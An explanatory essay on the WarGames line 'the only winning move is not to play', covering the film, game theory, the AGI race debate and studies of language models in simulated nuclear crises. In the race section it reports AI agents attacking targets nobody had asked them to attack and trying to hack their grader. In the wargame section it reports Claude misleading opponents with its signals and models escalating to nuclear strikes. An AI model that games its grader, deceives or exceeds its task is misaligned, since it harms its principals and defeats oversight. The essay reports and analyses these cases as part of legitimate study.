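# "The only winning move is not to play": the WarGames line in arguments about the AI race

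## The scene in WarGames and what the computer concludes

*WarGames* is a 1983 American thriller about a military computer that comes close to starting a nuclear war. John Badham directed it from a script by Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. In the last scene the computer simulates every nuclear war it can devise, finds that nobody wins any of them, and announces that "the only winning move is not to play". People now quote the line in arguments about artificial intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark uses it to urge governments and companies to stay out of a race to build AGI, and others use it to mock AI models that escalate in simulated wars.

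Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all of them. The computer in the film is much narrower and was built to play war games. Whether its advice about nuclear war also applies to AI depends on exactly what it concludes.

### From the missile silo to "Winner: None"

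The film opens in an underground launch centre, where two officers receive an order to fire their missile and cannot tell whether it is a drill, a malfunction or the real thing. Both must turn their keys together. The senior man takes his hand off his key and whispers "I'm sorry" while his junior points a gun at him. The order was a drill, and many other crews had also failed to launch. *Is this a game, or is it real?*, Mandel's essay on the film and the history of computer games, quotes John McKittrick's explanation that the men failed because "they knew what it meant to turn the key". McKittrick, a computer specialist at NORAD, the command that watches North America's skies for an attack, proposes taking people "out of the loop". NORAD hands the launch procedure to a computer called WOPR, for War Operation Plan Response, which constantly simulates World War III as a game.

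David Lightman, a high-school student in Seattle, reaches WOPR by telephone modem while looking for a company's new computer games. He guesses that the password of its designer, Stephen Falken, is Joshua, the name of Falken's dead son. The characters later call the program Joshua too. WOPR suggests chess, but David insists on "Global Thermonuclear War", takes the Soviet side and picks American cities as his targets. The simulated attack looks real on NORAD's screens. David breaks the connection, but WOPR continues, since its goal is to win and it cannot tell the game from reality. It answers "What's the difference?" when David asks whether this is a game or real.

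Falken helps David persuade the general at NORAD to wait and see whether the incoming missiles hit anything. Nothing is hit, because there are no incoming missiles. WOPR then starts working out the launch codes by trial and error so that it can fire the American missiles itself. Nobody can log in to stop it, and switching it off would launch the missiles automatically.

To stop WOPR, David has it play tic-tac-toe against itself by setting the number of players to zero. Lasker got the idea from a young hacker, David Scott Lewis. In Brown's *WarGames* (2008), an oral history of the film, Lasker remembers that you could call Lewis in the middle of the night, ask whether a computer can play games with itself, and hear, "Yes! Number of players: zero." Every game ends in a tie. The games get faster and faster as the film cuts between the grid and WOPR's progress on the codes, and then the lights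 go out.

WOPR now has the codes, but it does not fire. A map of the world replaces the grid, and WOPR runs through its war plans one after another. Lucas Sullivan writes in GamesRadar+ that they start simply, with "USSR First Strike" and "US First Strike", and get as far as "Zaire Alliance" and "Thai Subversion". Each ends with "Winner: None". After a silence, WOPR says, as quoted in Shmoop's *WarGames Quotes*, "A strange game. The only winning move is not to play." It gives up control of the missiles and asks, "How about a nice game of chess?", the offer David turned down at the start. Mandel takes this as a sign that the program has gone back to its routine, not as an expression of intelligence.

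Tic-tac-toe comes up once earlier in the film, where it supports nearly the opposite conclusion. David and a classmate, Jennifer, find Falken living under a false name on an island off Oregon, and at first he will not help them. In the dialogue, as Movie Mistakes' *Quotes from John Wood movies and TV shows* records it, Falken regrets that he never taught Joshua the most important lesson, futility, or "that there's a time when you should just give up". Jennifer says that she stopped playing tic-tac-toe because it is boring and always a tie. Falken agrees, but says the people in the war room still believe that they can win a nuclear war with "acceptable losses". He thinks the war is inevitable and sees no point in resisting it. Falken therefore takes the tie as a reason to let the war come, whereas Joshua later takes it as a reason not to start one. The comparison with tic-tac-toe can support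 either conclusion, depending on whether one thinks the pointless game is fighting the war or trying to prevent it.

### Research and reception

Lasker and Parkes wanted the plot to be plausible, but they were unsure whether an outsider could telephone a NORAD computer. They asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force. Ware had helped design NORAD's software. Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* that Ware told them some officers liked to work from home at the weekend and left a port open. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker says the message he remembers putting into the film was "don't get humans out of the loop", which is a point about who controls the weapons.

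The film cost $12 million and earned about $125 million worldwide. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. Four days later he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". By Kaplan's account, the question led fifteen months later to the directive NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which describes computer and telephone systems as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and similar attacks. The directive concerns break-ins like David's and has no bearing on WOPR's conclusion about war. Mark Weinberg, Reagan's assistant press secretary, who watched the film with him, told MEL Magazine that it reinforced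 the president's commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons. But Weinberg denied that films had shaped Reagan's views on those weapons, which he had formed long before.

### A draw and a catastrophe

WOPR's reasoning is easier to check with numbers. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, use a number called a payoff for the value of an outcome to a player. In tic-tac-toe, let a win have a payoff of 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game has only 765 essentially different positions, and a computer at Cambridge could already play it perfectly in 1952. It is a forced draw, meaning that neither player gets three in a row if both make their best moves. Playing well against a good opponent therefore has a payoff of 0, the same as not playing. Not playing only saves time, which was Jennifer's reason for giving the game up.

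If anything, playing is better than declining, because a perfect player never loses and can win if the opponent makes a bad mistake. Suppose X opens in the top left corner and O replies in the middle of the top row. X takes the centre, and O has to block the diagonal at the bottom right. X then takes the bottom left corner, which threatens two lines at once, and O can block only one of them. X therefore scores 0 against a perfect opponent and 1 against a careless one, whereas declining the game would score 0 against either.

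For nuclear war, by contrast, suppose each side's payoff is −100 if they fight and 0 if they do not. The −100 is only an illustration, and any heavy loss would work.

| Game | Both sides play as well as they can | Nobody plays |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| Global Thermonuclear War | −100 for each | 0 for each |

The label "Winner: None" in the middle column is correct for both games, but it hides the difference between them. A draw at tic-tac-toe leaves the players where they started, whereas a nuclear exchange leaves them far worse off, which is the whole reason to avoid one. The film presents the two results as one lesson. So does Mandel, who describes the computer learning that tic-tac-toe is unwinnable and extending "this logic" to World War III. WOPR's conclusion about nuclear war is sound, but repeated ties at tic-tac-toe are not evidence for it.

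The evidence would have to be the damage. According to McKittrick, WOPR estimates damage, counts the dead and looks for ways to "improve the score". A computer that scored wars this way could find more than the lack of a winner. It might find that one plan kills fewer Americans than another, or that one side ends up less ruined, and some strategists took such differences seriously. *Falken's Maze* (Grasso 2016), an article on the film's Cold War background, explains that Herman Kahn, who spent much of the 1950s at RAND, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* that the West could survive such a war. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, under which the United States would fight so that an attacker would lose more than it gained. Mandel thinks Falken's remark about the war room alludes to the public quarrel over the directive.

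A real calculation supports WOPR's conclusion better than the film does. According to Ambinder's *The Brink*, Colonel General Andrei Danilevich oversaw the Soviet Union's first large computer assessment of a nuclear war in the early 1970s. It found that in the best case, at least 80 million Soviet citizens would die and the country would lose more than 80 percent of its heavy industry. Few people would call that a win, even if the other side did worse.

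### Not launching and not building

WOPR has an advantage over any government because it plays both sides. It chooses both the American and the Soviet moves, so it never has to guess what an opponent will do, and when it decides not to play, it decides for both sides. The film hints at the harder problem. Among the papers David finds on Falken is an invented magazine article by Falken and McKittrick, "Poker and Armageddon: The Role of Bluffing in a Nuclear Standoff", which Grasso singles out. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and two rival governments are closer to that position than to tic-tac-toe, where everything is on the board. Players who each choose sensibly can still end up with a result that both dislike, as the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, two standard models of such rivalries, show in different ways. WOPR's restraint also does the United States no harm, because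 no Soviet attack is under way when it decides not to launch.

WOPR uses "not to play" to mean not launching. The people in the war room celebrate, and the American and Soviet missiles stay in their silos. Nobody in the film dismantles a weapon or stops building new ones. Afterward, the two countries still rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by keeping the ability to retaliate. Under mutual assured destruction, the Cold War form of deterrence, each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had anything to gain by striking. Grasso calls this a "chess-like stalemate", a fair description as long as neither side fires.

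The blogger NonZeroSumJames, in *Bayesian Games with Nukes*, reads the line as a summary of deterrence, though he quotes it as "The only way to win is not to play". If any launch leads automatically to the destruction of both countries, he argues, cooperation is the dominant strategy, meaning a player's best choice whatever the other player does. With the payoffs above, a side that holds its fire gets 0 if the other side does the same and −100 if the other side launches, while a side that launches gets −100 in either case. Holding fire is therefore weakly dominant, because it is better when the other side holds fire and equal when the other side launches.

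The argument holds only if retaliation is certain. If one side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, it might suffer little from striking first, and the other side could no longer feel safe holding its fire. NonZeroSumJames sees this danger in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when doubts about a first strike turned a fairly stable standoff into a game of guesses and probabilities.

WOPR's advice thus works for countries that have already built their weapons. A country that took "not to play" to mean not building any would have had nothing to retaliate with, and would have had to rely on an ally's arsenal or its rival's goodwill. The opening scene shows a related difficulty. An officer takes his hand off the launch key, refusing to play as WOPR later recommends, and NORAD treats this as a breakdown because a threat to retaliate does little to deter an attack if the crews will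 not carry it out.

People who apply the line to AGI usually mean that governments and companies should not build it, or at least not yet. In *WarGames*, both superpowers had faced the equivalent choice about nuclear weapons decades before the film's events, and both had chosen to build them.

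## The argument over staying out of the race to AGI

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies build powerful AI before their adversaries do. Max Tegmark replied that October in *The Hopium Wars*, which quotes *WarGames* by name and argues that no one can win the race.

### The entente strategy

Amodei calls his plan an "entente". In the passage Tegmark quotes, a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition then uses AI to build military superiority as a stick, and offers a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares the offer with Atoms for Peace,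 the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off taking the bargain than trying to "fight a superior foe". He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Amodei has defended the chip part of the plan most concretely. In January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he wrote that China was several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" during that time.

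Under this plan, the coalition can succeed without defeating anyone if it stays far enough ahead that its rivals give up. But it must also control the AI it builds, and Tegmark thinks it will not be able to.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark argues that the entente is against American interests, whatever one thinks of China. If the West scales quickly, he writes, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to get ahead. People are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the side that finishes first will have a system it cannot control, and it will make no difference which side built it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either finishes. In such a race, he writes, "the only winning move is not to play".

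The argument depends mainly on the claim about control. Tegmark points out that much of the work on "alignment", which means giving AI the goals its makers intend, only trains language models not to say bad things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He argues that a company is lying if it says it has a plan but must hide it from competitors, because a company that lost the race would be far better off if the winner's AGI were under control than if that AGI took over.

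If no developer could control AGI however long it worked on the problem, a Western project with no rivals would end just as badly, and China's reaction would not matter. Racing itself does the damage only if control is possible but takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains how it does so. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value, since a developer that cannot stop without falling behind gains little from learning that it should.

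Events since 2024 have given Tegmark's argument some support, and Amodei himself describes some of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recounts an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In a post that Smith reproduces in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and added that "we do not yet have a plan" to align superintelligence. Together, these reports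 are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control their current agents, but weaker evidence for the claim Tegmark's argument depends on, that developers will fail to learn how in time.

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, had made a more cautious version of the argument in Time in 2023. In an ordinary arms race, she wrote, a party can at least in theory get ahead and win. In an AI race the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. Whether it is depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how much one side's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. Grace wrote that "the winning move, where possible, is to leave the game" if each side's incentives do lead to a trap.

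Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everybody could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that it would be safer to sprint first and more carefully than Bob would. The riches are real and nobody has to turn back, so the analogy supports crossing slowly rather than not crossing. Tegmark wants AGI developers to stop until they can show that it is safe to continue.

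### Tool AI

Tegmark would stay out of the race to AGI but go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He includes AI for medical research, self-driving cars and customized education. He also includes today's military AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons.

Each country would set binding safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, with few or no rules for low-risk tools and strict ones for dangerous ones. The developer of an AGI would have to quantify the risk, as regulators require a failure rate for jet engines (currently below 0.0001 percent per hour). Until a developer could do so, AGI would be on hold like a drug awaiting approval. The rules would cover development as well as sale, as existing rules do for biological research that could start a pandemic.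 Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow. He thinks good AGI will be worth the wait if it takes another couple of decades.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, makes a similar proposal but draws a clearer line between tools and AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A tool may be strong in some of these but must not combine all three. Aguirre also argues that self-interest might be enough to persuade Beijing, because the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China if humanity lost control to AI.

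A country that followed this advice would be better placed than one that had declined to build nuclear weapons, since it would still have advanced military AI. Supporters of racing doubt that this would be enough to hold off a rival with a controlled AGI. The boundary is also difficult to enforce. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not AGI, yet they would have failed Tegmark's test of control, so his standard, read strictly, would already restrict some of the systems that companies build and use.

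### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what a country would do after building AGI first and keeping it under control. He thinks the United States could well beat China, since a race is easy to win while the other side is not running. But a public success would make China start racing in earnest and catch up in a year or two. In the meantime, the winner could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, license its AGI to Beijing, or do nothing and enjoy economic growth of more than 10 percent until rival AGIs arrived. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options, and without them the winner would lose its lead. The United States was in this position after building the atomic bomb. Gwern writes that John von Neumann's proposal to strike Moscow at once might have preserved the American monopoly, but that it "was never going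 to happen".

Aguirre reaches a bleaker conclusion by listing the ways a race to AGI can end. The racers may stop, either by agreement or because someone forces them to, or one may win and stop the others. They may also destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several may reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a winner could stop the others only by gaining overwhelming power over them, and governments that saw this coming would try to steal or destroy the project first. That could begin with sabotage and end in a catastrophic war. If several parties keep racing, they either lose control of their systems or face each other as hostile powers with extremely powerful AI. Stopping is the only good ending on his list, and he concedes that nobody will stop alone while each believes the others would rush ahead.

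He sees a way out if the participants realize that they are in a suicide race. He says this happened near the end of the Cold War, when both superpowers learned that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter, which would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker. Nuclear winter is a closer parallel to uncontrolled AGI than the standoff in *WarGames* is, because in both cases the danger comes from the weapon itself rather than from the other side's retaliation, as it does under mutual assured destruction.

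Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AGI would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. People who favour racing usually assume it would. But if AI improves step by step, it may not, because a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Big leads may also be hard to get. Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would keep out a determined state. A country that feared domination could therefore steal the leading model. It could also attack the data centre that runs it.

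Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open, because AI that finds better ways to build AI could turn a small lead into a large one. Amodei now says this feedback has begun, which makes their doubt somewhat less reassuring than it was in 2025. If their doubt is justified, winning the race is less valuable and coming second less dangerous than supporters of racing think.

### The case against stopping alone

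If one state stops alone, its rival may still build AGI, and may be less careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. He argues that projects linked to the Communist Party would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent. If they avoided those risks, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The country that stopped would therefore still be exposed to a loss of control, and would also risk being conquered.

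Conquest might also be permanent. Governments that abolish elections usually fall sooner or later, but supporters of racing fear that AGI would let an authoritarian state entrench its rule everywhere, with no outside power left to oppose it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat as the essence of this view, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Someone can hold this view and still take the danger of AI seriously. If conquest and an AI catastrophe are both irreversible, it is not obvious that a government should accept a large risk of conquest to avoid a smaller risk of catastrophe.

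Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in AI models and trail in robotics, factories or energy, and drones need all of these. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will stay obedient whenever the subject is China. That is not quite fair, since Amodei's sentence covers a Chinese loss of control as well as a Chinese victory. Amodei's contrast with American companies is more doubtful, because he admits in the same essay to incidents at Anthropic.

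American officials made a simpler case for racing. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that some guardrails were possible but said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the Associated Press story in ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted some safety measures, but said that losing America's edge over China "would be a national security threat". Saunders (2026) reports in *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves* that Johnson opposed a moratorium in television interviews that day. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was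 to "agree not to build it".

These arguments differ. Trump largely dismisses the danger, so he sees little reason not to race. Johnson accepts some danger but worries more about China. Sacks answers the companies rather than the worry about China, since American companies that followed his advice would give up the lead that Trump wants to keep. Other politicians did want a halt. In *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, Fadel (2026) interviewed a Democratic congressman with a bill for one. But Congress was divided and inactive, and in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged major legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

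All of this assumes that China will not stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they see no such certainty, and they argue that each side's actions affect the other's choices. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts only that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so it might still accept a different one. The entente offers adversaries a share of the benefits if they give up competing, which is hard to distinguish from permanent second place.

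Some people who would prefer a worldwide pause still oppose stopping alone. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues against what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). He wants a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If nobody can get one, he wants the most careful companies to be in the lead, which they could not be if they had already quit. They would stop together for as long as their joint lead lasted, perhaps two months or six, and use the time for alignment research with systems on the brink of superintelligence. They would release the result just before less careful competitors caught up.

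Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this backup plan is in practice the same as open racing. In both, he argued, the reasoning is that "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate. The one real difference is that Alexander's companies would use up their lead on safety instead of trying to keep it. But they would have to do so when the lead was most valuable, with competitors close behind.

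### Amodei's slowdown

By September 2026, Amodei no longer wanted to scale as fast as possible. He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

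Amodei's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Bauschard reports that without this last step, Amodei would let the democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. If that lead is six months, they can slow down by at most six months, and the year or two Amodei hopes for would need China's cooperation.

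In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a "grave danger". Other critics thought he was already conceding too much. Leavy (2026), for example, titled an article in the online magazine UnHerd *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

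In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and let the law control the pace at the frontier. It would also put a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic already uses a version with a 14-day limit internally, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

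Amodei has therefore moved toward Grace's advice to proceed carefully, but he keeps the entente's central condition that the democracies stay ahead. Tegmark would delay AGI until it is proven safe, however long that takes.

### Losing control or coming second

A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* said the central disagreement is whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than something close to eternal authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he thinks lasting authoritarian rule is much more likely than that if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs will want to race, but carefully, while someone who thinks AGI will almost certainly escape control will not want to race.

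An invented example shows how much the case for stopping depends on the chance of losing control of AGI. Suppose losing control does 100 units of harm to a country, coming second to a rival that keeps control does 30, and winning brings no benefit. Suppose also that a country that races will win, and that whoever builds AGI has a 20 percent chance of losing control of it. The expected harm from racing is then 20. If the country stops and the rival goes ahead, the expected harm is 44, which is the same 20 plus 80 percent of 30. Stopping makes sense only if it has more than about a 55 percent chance of persuading the rival to stop too. If the chance of losing control is 90 percent, the expected harm is 90 from racing and 93 from stopping alone, so a 4 percent chance of persuading the rival is enough.

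The harm from coming second also matters. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that the winner may be unable to dominate anyone, that harm might be 5 instead of 30. At a 20 percent risk of losing control, stopping would then be worthwhile with only a 17 percent chance of getting the rival to stop too.

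## The line as a joke, and how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Jim Purtilo, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, quoted WOPR in February 2026 to make fun of machines, rather than to warn people as Tegmark does. His remark appeared in a National Interest article about an experiment in which AI models threatened each other with nuclear weapons and often used them. Purtilo said that if today's AI recommends nuclear strikes in simulated wars, "our programming hasn't yet reached the sophistication of WOPR". QOSHE carries a copy of the article, *In Wargame Simulations, AI Models Keep Threatening to Nuke Each Other* (2026).

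Kenneth Payne, the professor of strategy at King's College London who ran the experiment, had already made his own joke. He announced his results in a post called *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), after WOPR's invitation to David, and its subtitle called the simulation "a WOPR". *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues 2025), a paper on language models in wargames, had used the same title earlier.

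Damien Walter's satire *80s Military Supercomputer Warns “Don’t let the humans make you play Tic-Tac-Toe”* (Walter 2024) makes fun of people who quote the film. In it, WOPR joins a WhatsApp group for AIs and complains that it has played 37 trillion games of tic-tac-toe since 1983. Before it can explain what is strange about the game, members of Generation X flood the group with the famous line, slightly misquoted and in capitals.

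The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, applied the line to the stock market. At the end of October 2025, in his first post on X since 2023, he shared a still from *The Big Short*, the film about that prediction, and wrote, "Sometimes, the only winning move is not to play". Newser's *Burry Issues Apparent Warning on Tech Bubble* (2025) called the message cryptic. Chisholm (2025), in *'Sometimes the only winning move is not to play,' says Michael Burry*, recognized the quotation and presumed it was about the boom in AI shares. By November 24, Burry had made his subject clear by comparing the chipmaker Nvidia with Cisco in the dot-com crash, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*.

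This was more a warning than a joke, and Burry did not follow it himself. *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) describes him as betting on a fall, which is another way of playing. He could have stayed out. An investor who owns no AI shares loses nothing on them in a crash, whatever other investors do, whereas a country that stays out of an arms race still has to live with a rival that joined.

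### Payne's simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the experiment behind Purtilo's joke, in which three language models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne loosely based the two states, Alpha and Beta, on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and a small army, while Beta had 347 warheads and a huge army. The crises ranged from a contest over rare minerals to fear of an imminent first strike.

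On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal, the move it announced, and an action, the move it actually made. The two did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could react to the other until the next turn. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

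Each model saw what its opponent had signalled and done over the previous five turns. If the opponent had made a nuclear move that went far beyond its signal, that betrayal stayed on the record for longer, losing about 15 percent of its weight each turn. Payne also gave nuclear-level moves a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that made the move knew that the escalation was unintended.

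Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert or moving them forward, in 95 percent of the games. By coincidence, Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons, in 95 percent of games. That is 20 of the 21, and the exception was the game between two copies of GPT-5.2. The models differed more in how far they went:

| Share of each model's 14 games | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
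|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest figure of the three in the last column, but its 14 percent comes from two games, and in both an accident turned a lesser move into all-out war. Gemini's 7 percent comes from one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn. The figures in the first column may be somewhat too high, because Payne counts every move at or above a limited nuclear strike as tactical use, and two of the higher moves are threats against cities, which a model could make without having fired anything.

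Claude used its signals to mislead. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the escalation scale, where nuclear moves begin, its actions went beyond its signals 70 percent of the time, and its opponents did not adapt. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and predictable, and it lost all four that it played against the other two models. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and 100 percent of games with one. In the contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then made a limited strike and won. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure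 from the effect of the scenario.

### Whether a model could back down

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of choices. Payne calls the pattern "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

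His scoring offers a simpler explanation for part of it. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A lead of five points won the game outright, and when time ran out the side with more territory won. A model that made a concession while its opponent kept fighting therefore lost territory, and one that surrendered lost the game. A player could back down but could not leave the game without losing. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the leader was told that three allies would reconsider their commitments at any sign of weakness, and in another, that the side striking first would "likely survive and dominate".

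A nuclear strike could also win the game, and two games ended in a knockout by nuclear attack exactly at the deadline. Fighting wore down each side's forces, but deaths did not affect who won, and a game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out war on the same turn. WOPR's screen shows "Winner: None" after every war, but Payne's rules usually produced a winner, so a model that escalated to avoid defeat was often playing his game correctly.

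Other recent tests share this feature. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and only one of them has nuclear weapons. If it launches, it destroys its rival and wins without any risk of retaliation. The instructions for *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for pairs of models, open with two routes to victory, nuclear and military, and mention peace only as a way to "force a draw". The designers acknowledge that this wording points the models toward victory. Because one side can win the war in each of these games, none of them can show whether a model would recognize a war that nobody wins.

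### Where the escalation comes from

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues 2024) raised the same worry before Payne's study. It had five earlier models run invented countries, with the same model playing every country in a game. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One model justified a nuclear attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it," according to Discover Magazine. That model was a version of GPT-4 not yet trained on human feedback, so the quote is a poor guide to the products people use.

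Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the models' behavior to the published texts from which they learn about nuclear strategy. The field's classics focus on threats, commitment and resolve. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while officials mostly voice their doubts in private. Far less has been available on how to end a nuclear war early or how to live with a defeat. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about both, partly so that models can learn from it.

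Dustin League and William Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from the game instead. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the AI players set their own goals and describe their moves in their own words. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

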